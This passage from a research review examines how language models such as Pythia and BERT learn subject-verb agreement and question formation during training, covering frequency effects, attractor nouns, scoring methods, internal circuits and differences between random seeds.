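| Plural, singular | The keys to the cabinet are | wrong | wrong |
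| Average | | 50% | 67% |

Michaelov and Arnett scored the models with the one-prefix method, so only the verb counts.

A model can average 67% here without identifying the subject, and it could reach 100% by matching the verb to the *first* noun. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues pointed out the same shortcut in BLiMP's attractor paradigms. High accuracy on all six types shows that the model isn't using either rule in the table, but it doesn't prove that the model has learned what a subject is.

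### From the more common form to the nearest noun

Early in training, the models chose "is" almost every time, so they were nearly always right when the subject was singular and nearly always wrong when it was plural. A model that had learned only word frequencies would do the same, because "is" occurs about 2.06 billion times in the Pile and "are" about 0.82 billion times.

Between roughly steps 128 and 512, accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects with either no attractor or a plural attractor. It didn't rise on plural subjects with a singular attractor, and it fell sharply on singular subjects with a plural attractor. A model that started matching the verb to the nearest noun would produce this pattern.

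After that, accuracy generally improved on all six types. At 410 million parameters, much of the improvement came quickly. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used a stricter score in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* and found that ten runs stayed below 2% through step 512, then reached a median of 96.9% by step 2,000.

The other verbs showed the reverse pattern. "Know" occurs 131 million times in the Pile and "knows" only 11 million times, because "know" is also the infinitive and the form used with "I" and "you". The models therefore preferred the plural form at first, much as Evanson and colleagues' GPT-2 runs did. When the nearest noun began to influence the models' choice of verb form, accuracy fell on plural subjects with a singular attractor ("The athletes near the bike know").

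This reversal is the best evidence in the study for the frequency explanation. Word frequency predicts the opposite preferences for "is" and "know", which a general bias towards singular or plural verbs couldn't produce.

It is harder to tell how abrupt the changes were, because Pythia has only three checkpoints from step 128 to step 512. The models train on about 800 million tokens between the first and last of these, so a steady change in that interval could look like a jump.

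### What the average hides

The average over all six types barely moved, and in some cases fell, until steps 256 to 512. The following invented figures for the four types with an attractor show how this can happen with "is" and "are":

| Subject and attractor | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Singular, plural | 94% | 38% | 84% |
| Plural, plural | 5% | 62% | 93% |
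| Plural, singular | 5% | 4% | 76% |
| Average | 50% | 50.5% | 88% |

Between the early and middle checkpoints, accuracy falls by 56 points on one type and rises by 57 on another, so the average hardly changes. A reader who saw only the average would think the model was still guessing at the middle checkpoint.

In sentences without an attractor, gains and losses don't cancel out in this way. A model that switched completely from always choosing "is" to matching the nearest noun would do better on plural subjects and no worse on singular ones, and its average over all six types would rise from 50% to 67%. The first visible rise in the average may therefore come partly from the nearest-noun rule, so it doesn't reliably show when the model learned agreement.

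Accuracy is more informative on the one sentence type where choosing the more common verb form and matching the nearest noun both give the wrong answer. For "is" and "are", this type has a plural subject and a singular attractor. For verbs like "know", where the plural form is more common, it has a singular subject and a plural attractor. If accuracy on this type is well above 50%, something other than word frequency or the nearest noun is influencing the choice.

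Michaelov and Arnett say that the separate curves begin to change far earlier than the average begins to rise. This is true of the preference for the more common form, but the nearest-noun effect begins at most a couple of checkpoints before the average rises, or a few hundred steps in this part of training.

### Differences between sizes, verbs and seeds

Average accuracy across the ten runs rose faster and further in larger models than in smaller ones. At 14 million parameters, it also began to rise later. The curves for individual runs were less stable in the small models too.

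Individual verbs mostly followed the same pattern, but the early preference for "stimulate" over "stimulates" was much weaker than for other verbs, and the preference briefly reversed at step 512 for a few verbs, including "observe". Frequency may explain the weaker preference for "stimulate", which is only 2.2 times as common as "stimulates" in the Pile, the smallest ratio of the fifteen verbs other than "be". But a model that used frequency alone would still choose "stimulate" every time, so context or noise must already have been changing some of the answers.

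Frequency could also affect *when* a verb changes. Suppose a model starts with probabilities proportional to word frequency. The log-odds in favour of "is" over "are" are then

$$\log\frac{2.06}{0.82}\approx0.92$$

and a plural noun before the verb has to shift them by more than 0.92 before the model prefers "are". For "know" over "knows", the same calculation gives 2.47. If the influence of the noun grew equally fast for both verbs, the model would start choosing "knows" after singular nouns later than it started choosing "are" after plural ones. Michaelov and Arnett don't date the change for each verb, but their curves could be used to check this.

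Michaelov and Arnett do report a clear delay for another group of verbs. Pythia's vocabulary has "admire" as one token but splits "admires" into two. For verbs like this, the preference for the plural form appeared even sooner than for unsplit verbs, but the subsequent changes generally came later, and the attractor caused a smaller drop. They suggest that this is because a model needs only the previous token to adjust a verb's first token to the noun before it, but needs the previous two to adjust the second token.

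The scoring of split verbs also matters a great deal. Michaelov and Arnett added the log-probabilities of the two tokens. They also tried averaging them, and after the early part of training every model then preferred the two-token singular form, whatever the subject. An invented example shows why. Say the two tokens of "admires" have probabilities 0.001 and 0.5, and "admire" has probability 0.002:

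| | Sum of logs | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| admires | −7.60 | −3.80 |
| admire | −6.21 | −6.21 |

"Admire" is four times as probable as "admires", but "admires" scores better on the average because its second token is easy to predict after the first. "Admire" would need a probability above 0.022 to score better.

Michaelov and Arnett plot each seed separately and note some variation, but they don't quantify how much the timing differs between seeds. The gaps between early checkpoints would hide many of these differences anyway.

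They describe the work as exploratory and warn that strong conclusions about how models learn grammar may be premature until someone tests more specific predictions. This caution is reasonable because six sentence types, three groups of verbs and five model sizes give 90 curves even before splitting by seed, and with that many curves it is easy to come up with an explanation after the fact. The main result is unlikely to be due to chance, since "is" and "know" show opposite patterns, but the smaller observations, such as the reversal for "observe", need a new test. The study also covers only English, attractors inside prepositional phrases and one family of models.

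### Longer and longer word sequences

Michaelov and Arnett propose that language models learn the frequencies of single words first, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences. A model that had learned only single-word frequencies would choose "is" over "are" everywhere, because it is more common. Once the model had learned word pairs, it would choose "are" after "cabinets", even when "cabinets" is not the subject.

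Chang and colleagues had already found this order in their five GPT-2 runs. They correlated each checkpoint's surprisals with those of n-gram models built from the same training text. The correlation with single-word frequencies peaked around step 1,000, and the correlations with two-, three-, four- and five-word models peaked later, in that order. The models' generated text changed accordingly. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of the passages contained the phrase "of the first".

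The runs were also most alike when their predictions matched word frequencies. They then diverged slightly, were least alike as their predictions approached the five-word statistics, and became more similar again. Fehlauer and colleagues found much the same in Pythia. If this carries over to agreement, the seed should make little difference to the early preference for "is" and more difference once the models start to use context.

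In the Parc models, Michaelov and colleagues found that all three architectures, with six seeds each, matched longer and longer word sequences in the same order, with almost no difference between seeds. One of the three, RWKV, is a recurrent network, which processes text quite differently from a transformer, so the order probably comes from the task of predicting the next word rather than from the transformer design.

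They also tried to predict the models' log-probabilities from three quantities:

- how common the word is
- how probable it is given the previous four words
- how similar its meaning is to the words before it

When word frequency had the most influence, these explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share fell afterwards but never below half. Even late in training, the models still gave common words more probability than the five-word statistics would predict. This bias was strongest in the small models, which may be one reason their agreement curves improved less.

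The timing of the phases varies much more than their order. Larger Pythia models went through them earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two Stanford GPT-2 models went through them later. The Parc and Stanford models also generally needed fewer steps than Pythia, even though each of their steps covers only a quarter as much text. In Chang and colleagues' runs, the peak for single words came after 33 million tokens, which Pythia reaches at about step 16. The range from step 128 to step 512 for the nearest-noun effect is therefore specific to Pythia.

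All of this evidence comes from ordinary text, not from agreement sentences. Michaelov and Arnett leave open whether their models were following word-pair statistics or had learned something more general about nearby words. One way to find out would be to look up the word-pair counts for each test item ("cabinets is" and "cabinets are", for example) and see whether the models made the errors those counts predict.

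Counts of word sequences can't easily explain the final improvement. In "The key to the cabinets is", the subject "key" is four words before the verb, so only sequences of at least five words include both. Most sequences that long are rare or absent even in a large corpus, and the 5-gram model in the BLiMP paper scored far below 50% on attractor sentences. To do well on attractor sentences, a model has to generalise beyond the exact phrases in its training text.

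### Whether local patterns count as grammar

Michaelov and Arnett give arguments for and against agreement tests. If a model can pass using word pairs alone, the test may not measure grammar at all. The problem extends beyond agreement, since 5-gram models average 63.2% on *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual set of minimal pairs for words like "ever". However, languages tend to keep related words close together, so a model that uses only nearby words will produce grammatical text most of the time. Local patterns might therefore explain much of a model's grammatical ability, and it would be odd to dismiss them as a flaw in the test.

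Both arguments seem right, but they address different questions. The second explains why a model writes mostly correct sentences. It doesn't help with sentences where making the verb agree with the nearest noun would be wrong, which are the ones that distinguish the English rule from its approximation.

Local patterns may also help a model learn the real rule. In *Collocational bootstrapping*, Hobbs and McCoy (2026) trained very small transformers on artificial sentences whose nouns were either all singular or all plural, so the training text fitted both the subject rule and the nearest-noun rule. They varied how strongly each verb went with particular subjects, as "barks" goes with "dog". For each setting, they trained ten runs and tested them on sentences like "By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts", where agreeing with either the first noun or the nearest noun gives the wrong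 verb form.

When every subject was equally likely, the models did badly on sentences where the other nouns differed in number from the subject. When each verb had very predictable subjects, they did badly on new combinations of subject and verb. When subjects were moderately predictable, they were almost perfect on both. A moderate tendency for certain nouns and verbs to occur together was apparently enough for the models to learn which noun the verb depends on. The experiment used 40 nouns, 40 verbs and 12,000 sentences per run, so it shows that models can learn agreement this way, but not whether the Pythia models did.

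Fully trained models also have some knowledge of number that they can't get from word statistics. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), Studdiford and Misra taught two vision-language models a pair of new nouns, one for a picture of a single creature and one for a picture of several. The captions were identical apart from the noun, so only the pictures showed which noun was plural. The models then chose the right verb more often than chance, even with three attractors between the subject and the verb, although they did worse than with familiar nouns. These models have 2 and 4 billion parameters and had far more training than a Pythia model at step 512, so the result applies to the end of training, not the early stages.

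The noun nearest the verb still affects agreement in fully trained models, however. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested eleven such models on sentences like "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed". Without a plural attractor such as "posters", "were" was on average 7.2 bits more surprising than "was". A plural attractor reduced the difference by 2.3 bits, to 4.9. That still made "were" about thirty times less probable than "was", so a test that only counts right answers would usually miss the effect.

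Attractors affect people too, who read the wrong verb faster when a plural noun comes before it, so some influence from attractors is compatible with knowing the rule. The Pythia models at step 512 differ from people in that the attractor often determined their answer.

### Hidden breakthroughs

Researchers disagree about whether language models learn suddenly or gradually. Michaelov and Arnett conclude that models learn agreement in a third way, through a series of "hidden breakthroughs". They take the term from *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025), which argues that many sudden gains at different times can add up to a smooth curve. If a model learned ten equally important skills in ten separate jumps, each jump would raise its average score by only a tenth of the total gain.

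Kangaslahti and colleagues look for such jumps without deciding in advance which skills to test. They divide the change in each token's prediction error among the main directions in which the model's weights moved, then group tokens whose error changed at the same time along the same direction. A breakthrough counts as hidden if it starts after the ordinary error curve has flattened.

The method was first tested on a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. One skill it needed was carrying a digit. When tokens were grouped by their ordinary error curves, carries made up at most 51% of any group. When the error was split by direction, they made up 97% of the best group.

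They then applied it to a model with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Many of the groups corresponded to simple grammatical patterns. The model improved on one group of noun phrases while getting worse on a similar-looking group, as Pythia did with the agreement conditions.

In the Wikipedia model, the ordinary error curves for these groups stayed smooth except very early in training, and the jumps appeared only after the error was divided by direction. The changes in agreement, by contrast, show up in plain accuracy once the sentences are sorted by type. The Wikipedia results make it more plausible that averages hide sudden changes, but they don't confirm that models learn agreement in stages. Kangaslahti and colleagues also note that one direction may mix several skills, and that the method would take a lot of computation for larger models.

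A sharp change in accuracy on one type of sentence can still come from gradual learning. In the calculation for "is" and "are", a plural noun has to shift the log-odds by 0.92 before the answer changes. If this shift grew steadily from 0 to 2, accuracy on plural subjects would stay near zero for almost half of that time, then rise quickly as the log-odds crossed zero on one item after another. Plotting the log-odds would show whether the models' preferences also changed abruptly.

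Averaging over seeds can hide sudden jumps in accuracy, just as averaging over sentence types can. If each of ten runs went from 0% to 100% at a different checkpoint, their mean would rise ten points at a time, even though no run had learned gradually.

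## Internal structure and the onset of grammatical accuracy

An accuracy curve shows when a model starts giving the right answers, but not what changed inside it. Accuracy might jump when the model forms the mechanism that produces those answers, or later, when a mechanism that has been growing for some time becomes strong enough to change which sentence the model scores higher. The mechanism could also keep changing after accuracy has levelled off. Several groups have tried to find out which of these happens by examining the internals of models at successive checkpoints, first in BERT and later in the Pythia family.

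### Attention and grammar in BERT

Transformers move information between words through components called *attention heads*. For each word, a head gives a weight to every other word, and words with larger weights contribute more to the head's output for that word. In fully trained BERT models, some heads put their largest weights on grammatically related words. In "The bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "ugly" to "nests" and another "nests" to "builds". Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues call this tendency *syntactic attention structure* in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They trained BERT from three random seeds to see when it appears.

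The measurement uses the attention head that best recovers each type of grammatical relation. The word with the largest attention weight counts as that head's prediction. The score is the share of words in 1,000 newspaper documents that these heads match with the right partner.

They also tested each checkpoint on BLiMP. BERT can't score a sentence from left to right, so they hid each token in turn, took its log-probability given all the others, and added up the results.

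To date a sudden change in either score, they used a formula that finds the point of greatest acceleration:

$$\mathrm{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\Big\{\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]\Big\}$$

Here $f(t)$ is the score at step $t$ and $\Delta$ is a fixed number of steps. The first bracket is the gain over the next $\Delta$ steps, and the second is the gain over the previous $\Delta$ steps. With invented accuracies and $\Delta=5{,}000$, it works like this:

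| Step | Accuracy | Next gain | Previous gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% | | | |
| 10,000 | 51% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 15,000 | 52% | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 20,000 | 60% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 25,000 | 70% | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| 30,000 | 72% | | | |

The formula places the break at step 15,000, although accuracy rises fastest between steps 20,000 and 25,000. It therefore identifies the start of a rise rather than its steepest part. It also finds a break in every curve, even one that only fluctuates, because some point always has the largest difference.

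In all three runs, the attention score rose sharply within a brief window and then levelled off, and BLiMP accuracy jumped shortly afterwards. Chen and colleagues call these two breaks the *structure onset* and the *capabilities onset*. Both occurred during a steep drop in prediction error between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The BLiMP jump remained when they replaced accuracy with the grammatical sentence's share of the pair's combined probability, so it wasn't caused by scoring each answer as either right or wrong.

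They could not confirm the order of the two onsets in the public MultiBERTs runs, whose checkpoints are too far apart.

### Suppressing the structure during training

One event can come before another without causing it. To test whether the attention structure matters for grammar, Chen and colleagues trained further models with an extra term in the training objective:

$$L(x)=L_{\text{prediction}}(x)+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

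$D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight that any head puts on the link between $x_i$ and one of those words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises the structure and a negative one rewards it. Each version had three seeds.

| Training | Prediction error, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 75% |
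| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 62% |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 77% |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% | 76% |

When the penalty stayed on, the attention score never rose sharply and BLiMP accuracy never jumped. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. Their results suggest that it helps a lot, but the suppressed models still scored well above 50%. By step 300,000 they scored about the same as the 5-gram model in the original BLiMP paper (61.2%), which suggests that they had learned mostly local patterns. The reported standard errors also imply an uncertainty of about 4 points on the 7-point gap at step 100,000, and about 7 points on the later 13-point gap.

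The penalty probably affected more than grammar. Grammatically related words are often neighbours, and the suppressed models attended less to nearby words in general, which may explain some of the drop in BLiMP accuracy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a factor closely tied to the structure could be responsible, but they think their intervention is specific enough that this is a minor concern.

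Briefly suppressing the attention structure made it appear sooner once the penalty ended. After much longer suppression, the sharp rise never came, even with the penalty removed.

If the structure matters so much, we might expect finished models with more of it to be better at grammar. Chen and colleagues checked this in the 25 finished MultiBERTs runs and found no correlation between the attention score and BLiMP accuracy. (The $R^2$ they report is −317, which an ordinary fitted line can't produce on its own data, so the number doesn't measure how weak the relation is.)

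The two results are compatible if a model needs only a certain amount of the structure. All the finished runs may have had enough, in which case the remaining differences between them wouldn't affect grammar. The models trained with a reward for the structure fit this explanation, since they scored about the same on BLiMP as ordinary models. A comparison of finished seeds can therefore miss something that every run needed during training.

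### Polarity items and gaps in Pythia-1B

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, looked for the parts of Pythia-1B that affect its predictions on two harder constructions. They used pairs of grammatical sentences that call for different next words:

- "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", followed by "any", against "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed", followed by "some"
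- "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of", followed by a full stop, against the same words with "that" in place of "who", followed by "him"

Their main method, *distributed alignment search*, learns a single direction in the model's internal state at one layer and one word of the sentence. It then runs the model on one sentence while replacing the value along that direction with the value from a second sentence that calls for a different next word. If the prediction shifts towards the second sentence's next word, that part of the model affects the choice of word.

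At step 1,000, information about "No" went almost directly from that word to the end of the sentence. By step 2,000 it also passed through "has" in the middle layers, and by step 3,000 through "that" as well. The mechanism for the second construction took longer to develop. At step 2,000 the model used "who" or "that", the first "the" and the last word, but the verb "forged" became part of the mechanism only after step 10,000.

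Arora and colleagues conclude that the model learned both mechanisms in discrete stages rather than gradually. The checkpoints can't really establish this, because a route that grew steadily between steps 1,000 and 2,000 would also appear as a new stage at step 2,000. The checkpoints also come from only one run, so we can't tell whether another seed would add the same words in the same order.

The method also finds effects where none should exist, including in a newly initialised model. To measure this problem, Arora and colleagues tested the method on an arbitrary task, making the model predict "dog" and "give" instead of the real next words. In the finished Pythia-1B, the method's effect averaged 10.7 on a log-odds scale across all 29 of their tasks. Subtracting its effect on the arbitrary task reduced this to 3.3, lower than the 4.2 for a simple linear probe. The two methods mostly agreed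 on *which* words mattered at each layer, so the locations of the effects are more trustworthy than their sizes. Those locations suggest that the mechanism kept gaining parts after it first appeared.

### Scoring one sentence or both

Yao and colleagues tracked subject-verb agreement in many more runs, covering all ten seeds of Pythia-410M as well as Pythia-1B. They used sentence beginnings like "The guard near the doctors", arranged in 192 pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural ("guard" or "guards"). A model gets credit for a pair only if it chooses the right verb form in both sentences.

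| | Step 512 | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, median of ten runs | below 2% | 96.9% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-410M, range at step 2,000 | | 88.5–100% | |
| Pythia-1B | below 2% | 99.0% | 94.8% |

The models scored below 2% because they preferred the singular verb whatever the subject was, so they got one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong. Guessing separately on each sentence would give 25%. Counting each sentence alone, as Michaelov and Arnett did, gives the models' preference for the singular a score of 50%.

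A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun also gets 0% on these pairs, because the nearest noun is the same in both sentences:

| Rule the model follows | Each sentence alone | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the singular | 50% | 0% |
| Match the nearest noun | 50% | 0% |
| Guess on each sentence | 50% | 25% |
| Match the first noun | 100% | 100% |

Scoring both sentences therefore distinguishes guessing from consistently applying a wrong rule, which single-sentence scoring can't do unless the results are split by sentence type. Neither method rules out the first-noun shortcut.

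The two scores have a simple relation. If $B$ is the share of pairs with both sentences right and $O$ is the share with exactly one right, accuracy on single sentences is

$$A=B+\frac{O}{2}$$

If no pair has both sentences wrong, then $O=1-B$ and $A=(1+B)/2$. Under that assumption, the median Pythia-410M run's single-sentence accuracy would go from about 50% to 98% and end at 96%, while its pair accuracy goes from almost 0% to 97% and ends at 92%. The jump would be half as large, though the model's behaviour is the same. The spread between seeds at step 2,000 would also halve, from 11.5 points to just under 6. Because 80% of single sentences corresponds to 60% of pairs, a rule that dates learning to when accuracy reaches 80% would give an earlier date with single-sentence scoring.

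Studies of Pythia-1B show this difference. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) measured the model's accuracy on BLiMP's agreement paradigms, scoring one choice per pair. The accuracy curve starts near 50% at step 64 and passes 90% by step 2,000. Yao and colleagues' curve for the same model starts near zero. The studies also used different test sentences, but the starting points differ mainly because of the scoring.

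Gradual changes in log-odds can look sudden under either kind of scoring. Let $b$ be the model's general preference for the singular verb, in log-odds, and let $d$ be how far the subject shifts that preference in the right direction. The model gets both sentences of a pair right only when

$$d>|b|$$

When $d$ passes $|b|$, the score for the pair rises from 0 to 1 if both sentences must be right, and from 0.5 to 1 if each sentence is scored separately.

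### Measuring whether a component matters

Yao and colleagues also used a measure without this threshold. Their *agreement gap* is the average log-ratio of the probabilities of two verb forms:

$$G^{b}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(v_b\mid b)}{P(v_s\mid b)}\right]$$

Here $b$ is one sentence of a pair, $s$ is the other, and $v_b$ and $v_s$ are the verb forms that fit them. The gap is positive when the model mostly prefers the right verb. When half the sentences labelled $b$ have singular subjects and half have plural ones, a general preference for the singular cancels out, leaving the average influence of the subject. The median gap across the ten runs rose slightly, from 3.35 at step 2,000 to 3.39 at the end, while accuracy fell by five points. In Pythia-1B, the errors that remained at the end were on sentences where the subject and the nearest noun differ in number.

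The gap is also the basis for deciding which parts of a model are responsible for agreement. A group of components $C$ is *necessary* to the extent that the gap disappears when researchers replace the components' activity with its average over many sentences. It is *sufficient* to the extent that giving the components the activity they have in the other sentence makes the model choose the other sentence's verb:

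$$\mathrm{Nec}(C)=\frac{G^{b}-G^{C\leftarrow\text{average}}}{G^{b}},\qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C)=\frac{G^{b}-G^{C\leftarrow s}}{G^{b}-G^{s}}$$

$G^{s}$ is the gap when the model processes the other sentence in full, still measured in favour of $v_b$, so it is normally negative. For example, Yao and colleagues put together a small circuit in the finished Pythia-1B from one attention head and 18 *neurons*, single units in the layers that process each word between attention steps. The model's normal gap was 3.48. It fell to 0.76 when they averaged out the circuit, and to −2.29 when they swapped in activity from the other sentence:

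$$\mathrm{Nec}=\frac{3.48-0.76}{3.48}=78\%,\qquad \mathrm{Suff}=\frac{3.48-(-2.29)}{3.48-(-3.48)}=83\%$$

Changing the head along with all the neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, gave only slightly higher values of 83% and 88%.

Ten of the 18 neurons respond to the subject. They are active for plural nouns and nearly inactive for singular nouns and words that aren't nouns. The head carries the information to the end of the phrase, where the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb. Five of these eight push towards the wrong verb, and averaging out those five increased the agreement gap by about 25%.

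The circuit worked about as well on sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%. But when an adverb such as "often" came just before the verb, sufficiency fell to 42%. The circuit is therefore a large part, but not all, of how Pythia-1B handles agreement. Yao and colleagues also chose some of its neurons by hand and don't claim that it is the smallest possible circuit.

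### The mechanism after accuracy levels off

To follow the mechanism over training, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject by how strongly each seemed to support the right verb, then counted how many top-ranked neurons it took for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. In the median Pythia-410M run, this number fell from about 470 at step 2,000 to 16 at step 50,000. The models were already good at agreement at step 2,000, so most of this reduction had little effect on accuracy.

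The count covers only neurons at the subject. In Pythia-1B, neurons at later words became much more important during the same period, so part of the apparent shrinkage may come from processing shifting to those words. With a stricter threshold of 70%, the count for Pythia-1B also rose again at the end.

The attention heads that mattered most also changed. At step 2,000, Pythia-1B relied mostly on two heads in layer 15. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training. Many neurons that had passed information to a layer 15 head, or received it from one, gradually switched to the layer 13 head.

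Bayazit and colleagues found similar changes in Pythia-1B with a different method. They trained a *crosscoder*, a network that describes a model's internal states at several checkpoints with one shared list of features, so that researchers can compare each feature's effect across checkpoints. They estimated how much each feature contributed to agreement at three checkpoints. One feature that responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students", had 2% of its total effect at step 512, 68% at step 2,000 and 30% at step 143,000.

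Early features often responded to particular pieces of words, such as "-ans" in "vans", while later ones responded to broader classes like prepositions. Many important features mattered mainly at step 2,000 or mainly at the end of training, although accuracy hardly changed in between. Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand and estimated each feature's effect instead of measuring it by removing the feature, so individual labels may be wrong. Still, results from two quite different methods now agree that the mechanism in this model kept changing after accuracy levelled off.

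Neither study shows whether the mechanism began to form before accuracy jumped. Yao and colleagues' measures are unstable in a model that hasn't learned agreement, because they divide by the agreement gap or by a difference between gaps, and both are close to zero in such a model. The earliest useful evidence is from Pythia-1B at step 1,000, when the two heads in layer 15 were already the most important. That checkpoint is at the start of the period in which most of the runs learned agreement. To see what came before, researchers would need checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 and a measure that works when the gap is small.

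### Different circuits in different seeds

The ten Pythia-410M runs learned agreement at about the same time, but their mechanisms changed at different speeds and in different places. The table gives the number of subject neurons needed to reach 50%, along with the layer of the most important head, counting from 0 to 23:

| Seed | Step 2,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 | Layer of leading head, step 2,000 and end |
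|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 22, same head |
| 1 | 462 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 19, same head |
| 2 | 345 | 29 | 23 | 48 | 23, then 21 |
| 3 | 491 | 14 | 12 | 30 | 23, then another head in 23 |
| 4 | 446 | 160 | 35 | 255 | 17, then 22 |
| 5 | 477 | 178 | 58 | 29 | 20, same head |
| 6 | 569 | 15 | 9 | 8 | 21, then 22 |
| 7 | 473 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 17, same head |
| 8 | 467 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 22, then 16 |
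| 9 | 472 | 24 | 36 | 58 | 23, then 16 |

Small differences in the neuron counts mean little, because Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and estimated the values in between. Large differences are harder to dismiss, such as the one at step 18,000, when seeds 4 and 5 needed at least 160 neurons and no other run needed more than 29.

The leading head changed in six runs and stayed the same in four. Even in those four, the set of the three most important heads changed. The leading head moved to an earlier layer in three runs, as it did in Pythia-1B, and to a later layer in two, so there is no common direction. All the leading heads ended up in the last third of the model.

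Yao and colleagues single out seeds 3 and 4 because their circuits grew abruptly late in training. Van der Wal and colleagues had identified these as the two failed runs, and the growth began when each run's loss spiked, around steps 83,000 and 123,000. Seed 5 trained normally even though its circuit shrank as slowly as seed 4's, so slow shrinking wasn't an early sign of failure.

Seeds 2 and 9 also ended with larger circuits than they had at step 50,000, although neither run failed, and seed 9 ended with more neurons than seed 3. In these runs, the failed seeds differed from the others in replacing nearly every neuron, not in growing their circuits. Seed 3 kept none of its 12 earlier neurons and seed 4 kept one of 35, while seed 2 kept all 23 and seed 9 kept 34 of 36.

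Seeds 2 and 9 also had the weakest leading heads at the end of training. Their scores, taking the lower of necessity and sufficiency, were 34% and 32%, compared with 49% to 88% in the other eight runs. Agreement in these two runs apparently depended on more neurons and heads, with no single head accounting for most of it.

Of the two failed runs, seed 4 lost much of its ability to make verbs agree and had to relearn it, and training ended before its new circuit could shrink much. Seed 3 replaced all of its subject neurons without a comparable loss of accuracy, so its accuracy curve does not show that the mechanism changed.

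## Runs that learn different rules from the same data

The ten Pythia-410M runs relied on different neurons and attention heads, but all of them were good at agreement by step 2,000. Runs with different seeds can also give different answers. If the training text is compatible with two rules, some runs may learn one rule and some the other, and the average accuracy across all the runs then doesn't describe either group.

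In the clearest example, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using 80 seeds for each setting.

### Two ways to form a question

The statement "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes the question "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" At least two rules produce this question. The *linear* rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. The *hierarchical* rule, which English follows, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. In this statement "does" is both, so both rules give the same result, as they do for every question in the training data.

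In the test statements, the subject contains a clause with an auxiliary of its own, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Here the rules give different results:

- linear: "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"
- hierarchical: "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

A model that follows the hierarchical rule scores about 100% on the test, and one that follows the linear rule scores about 0%. As with scores far below chance on BLiMP, a score near 0% means that the run consistently applies the wrong rule.

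The training data also contained statements that the model only had to copy. Some were *centre-embedded*, with a clause between the subject and its verb, like the test statement above. Others were *right-branching*, with any extra clause at the end. Copying doesn't move any words, so these sentences don't indicate which question rule is correct. But to predict "does" after "My unicorn who doesn't sing", a model has to keep track of the subject across the clause, which may also favour the hierarchical rule for questions.

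*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), an earlier study with the same kind of data, found that none of 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule when the copied statements were all right-branching. Most runs learned it when the statements were all centre-embedded.

### Eighty runs per setting

Zhao and colleagues varied the share of centre-embedded sentences among the copied statements. At a share of 10%, the runs split into one group with 0% accuracy and another with 80–100%. At shares of 90% and 100%, the runs still split into two groups, with accuracy close to 0% and 100%. Some runs learned the linear rule even when the training set had no right-branching statements to copy.

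They also varied the number of layers, keeping the share of centre-embedded sentences at 90%:

| Layers | Test accuracy across 80 seeds |
|---|---|
| 3 | One cluster around 70%, with a few runs at 100% |
| 6 | Most runs at 100%, some at 0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the three-layer models lack the capacity to learn either rule properly. Qin and colleagues put the score from guessing at about 25% on this test, so a model that scores 70% has still learned a good deal but applies it inconsistently. The extra layers helped most runs, but six-layer runs that learned the linear rule did far worse than a typical three-layer run.

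Results that fall into two clusters are called *bimodal*. Small samples often look clustered by accident, so Zhao and colleagues used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the observed results are from the closest distribution with a single peak:

$$D=\min_{G\ \text{with one peak}}\ \max_x\,\big|F(x)-G(x)\big|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of runs that score $x$ or less, and $G$ is the same quantity for a single-peaked distribution. The dip for the question task was too large to attribute to chance. This rules out a single peak but doesn't establish that there are exactly two.

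Scoring each answer as right or wrong could have created the clusters by pushing runs with nearly equal preferences to opposite ends of the scale. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the negative log-probability of the correct questions, which has no threshold. The runs still formed separate clusters, so the two groups differ in the probability they assign to the correct questions. The jump Chen and colleagues found on BLiMP also remained when they used a continuous score.

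### Checking the averages

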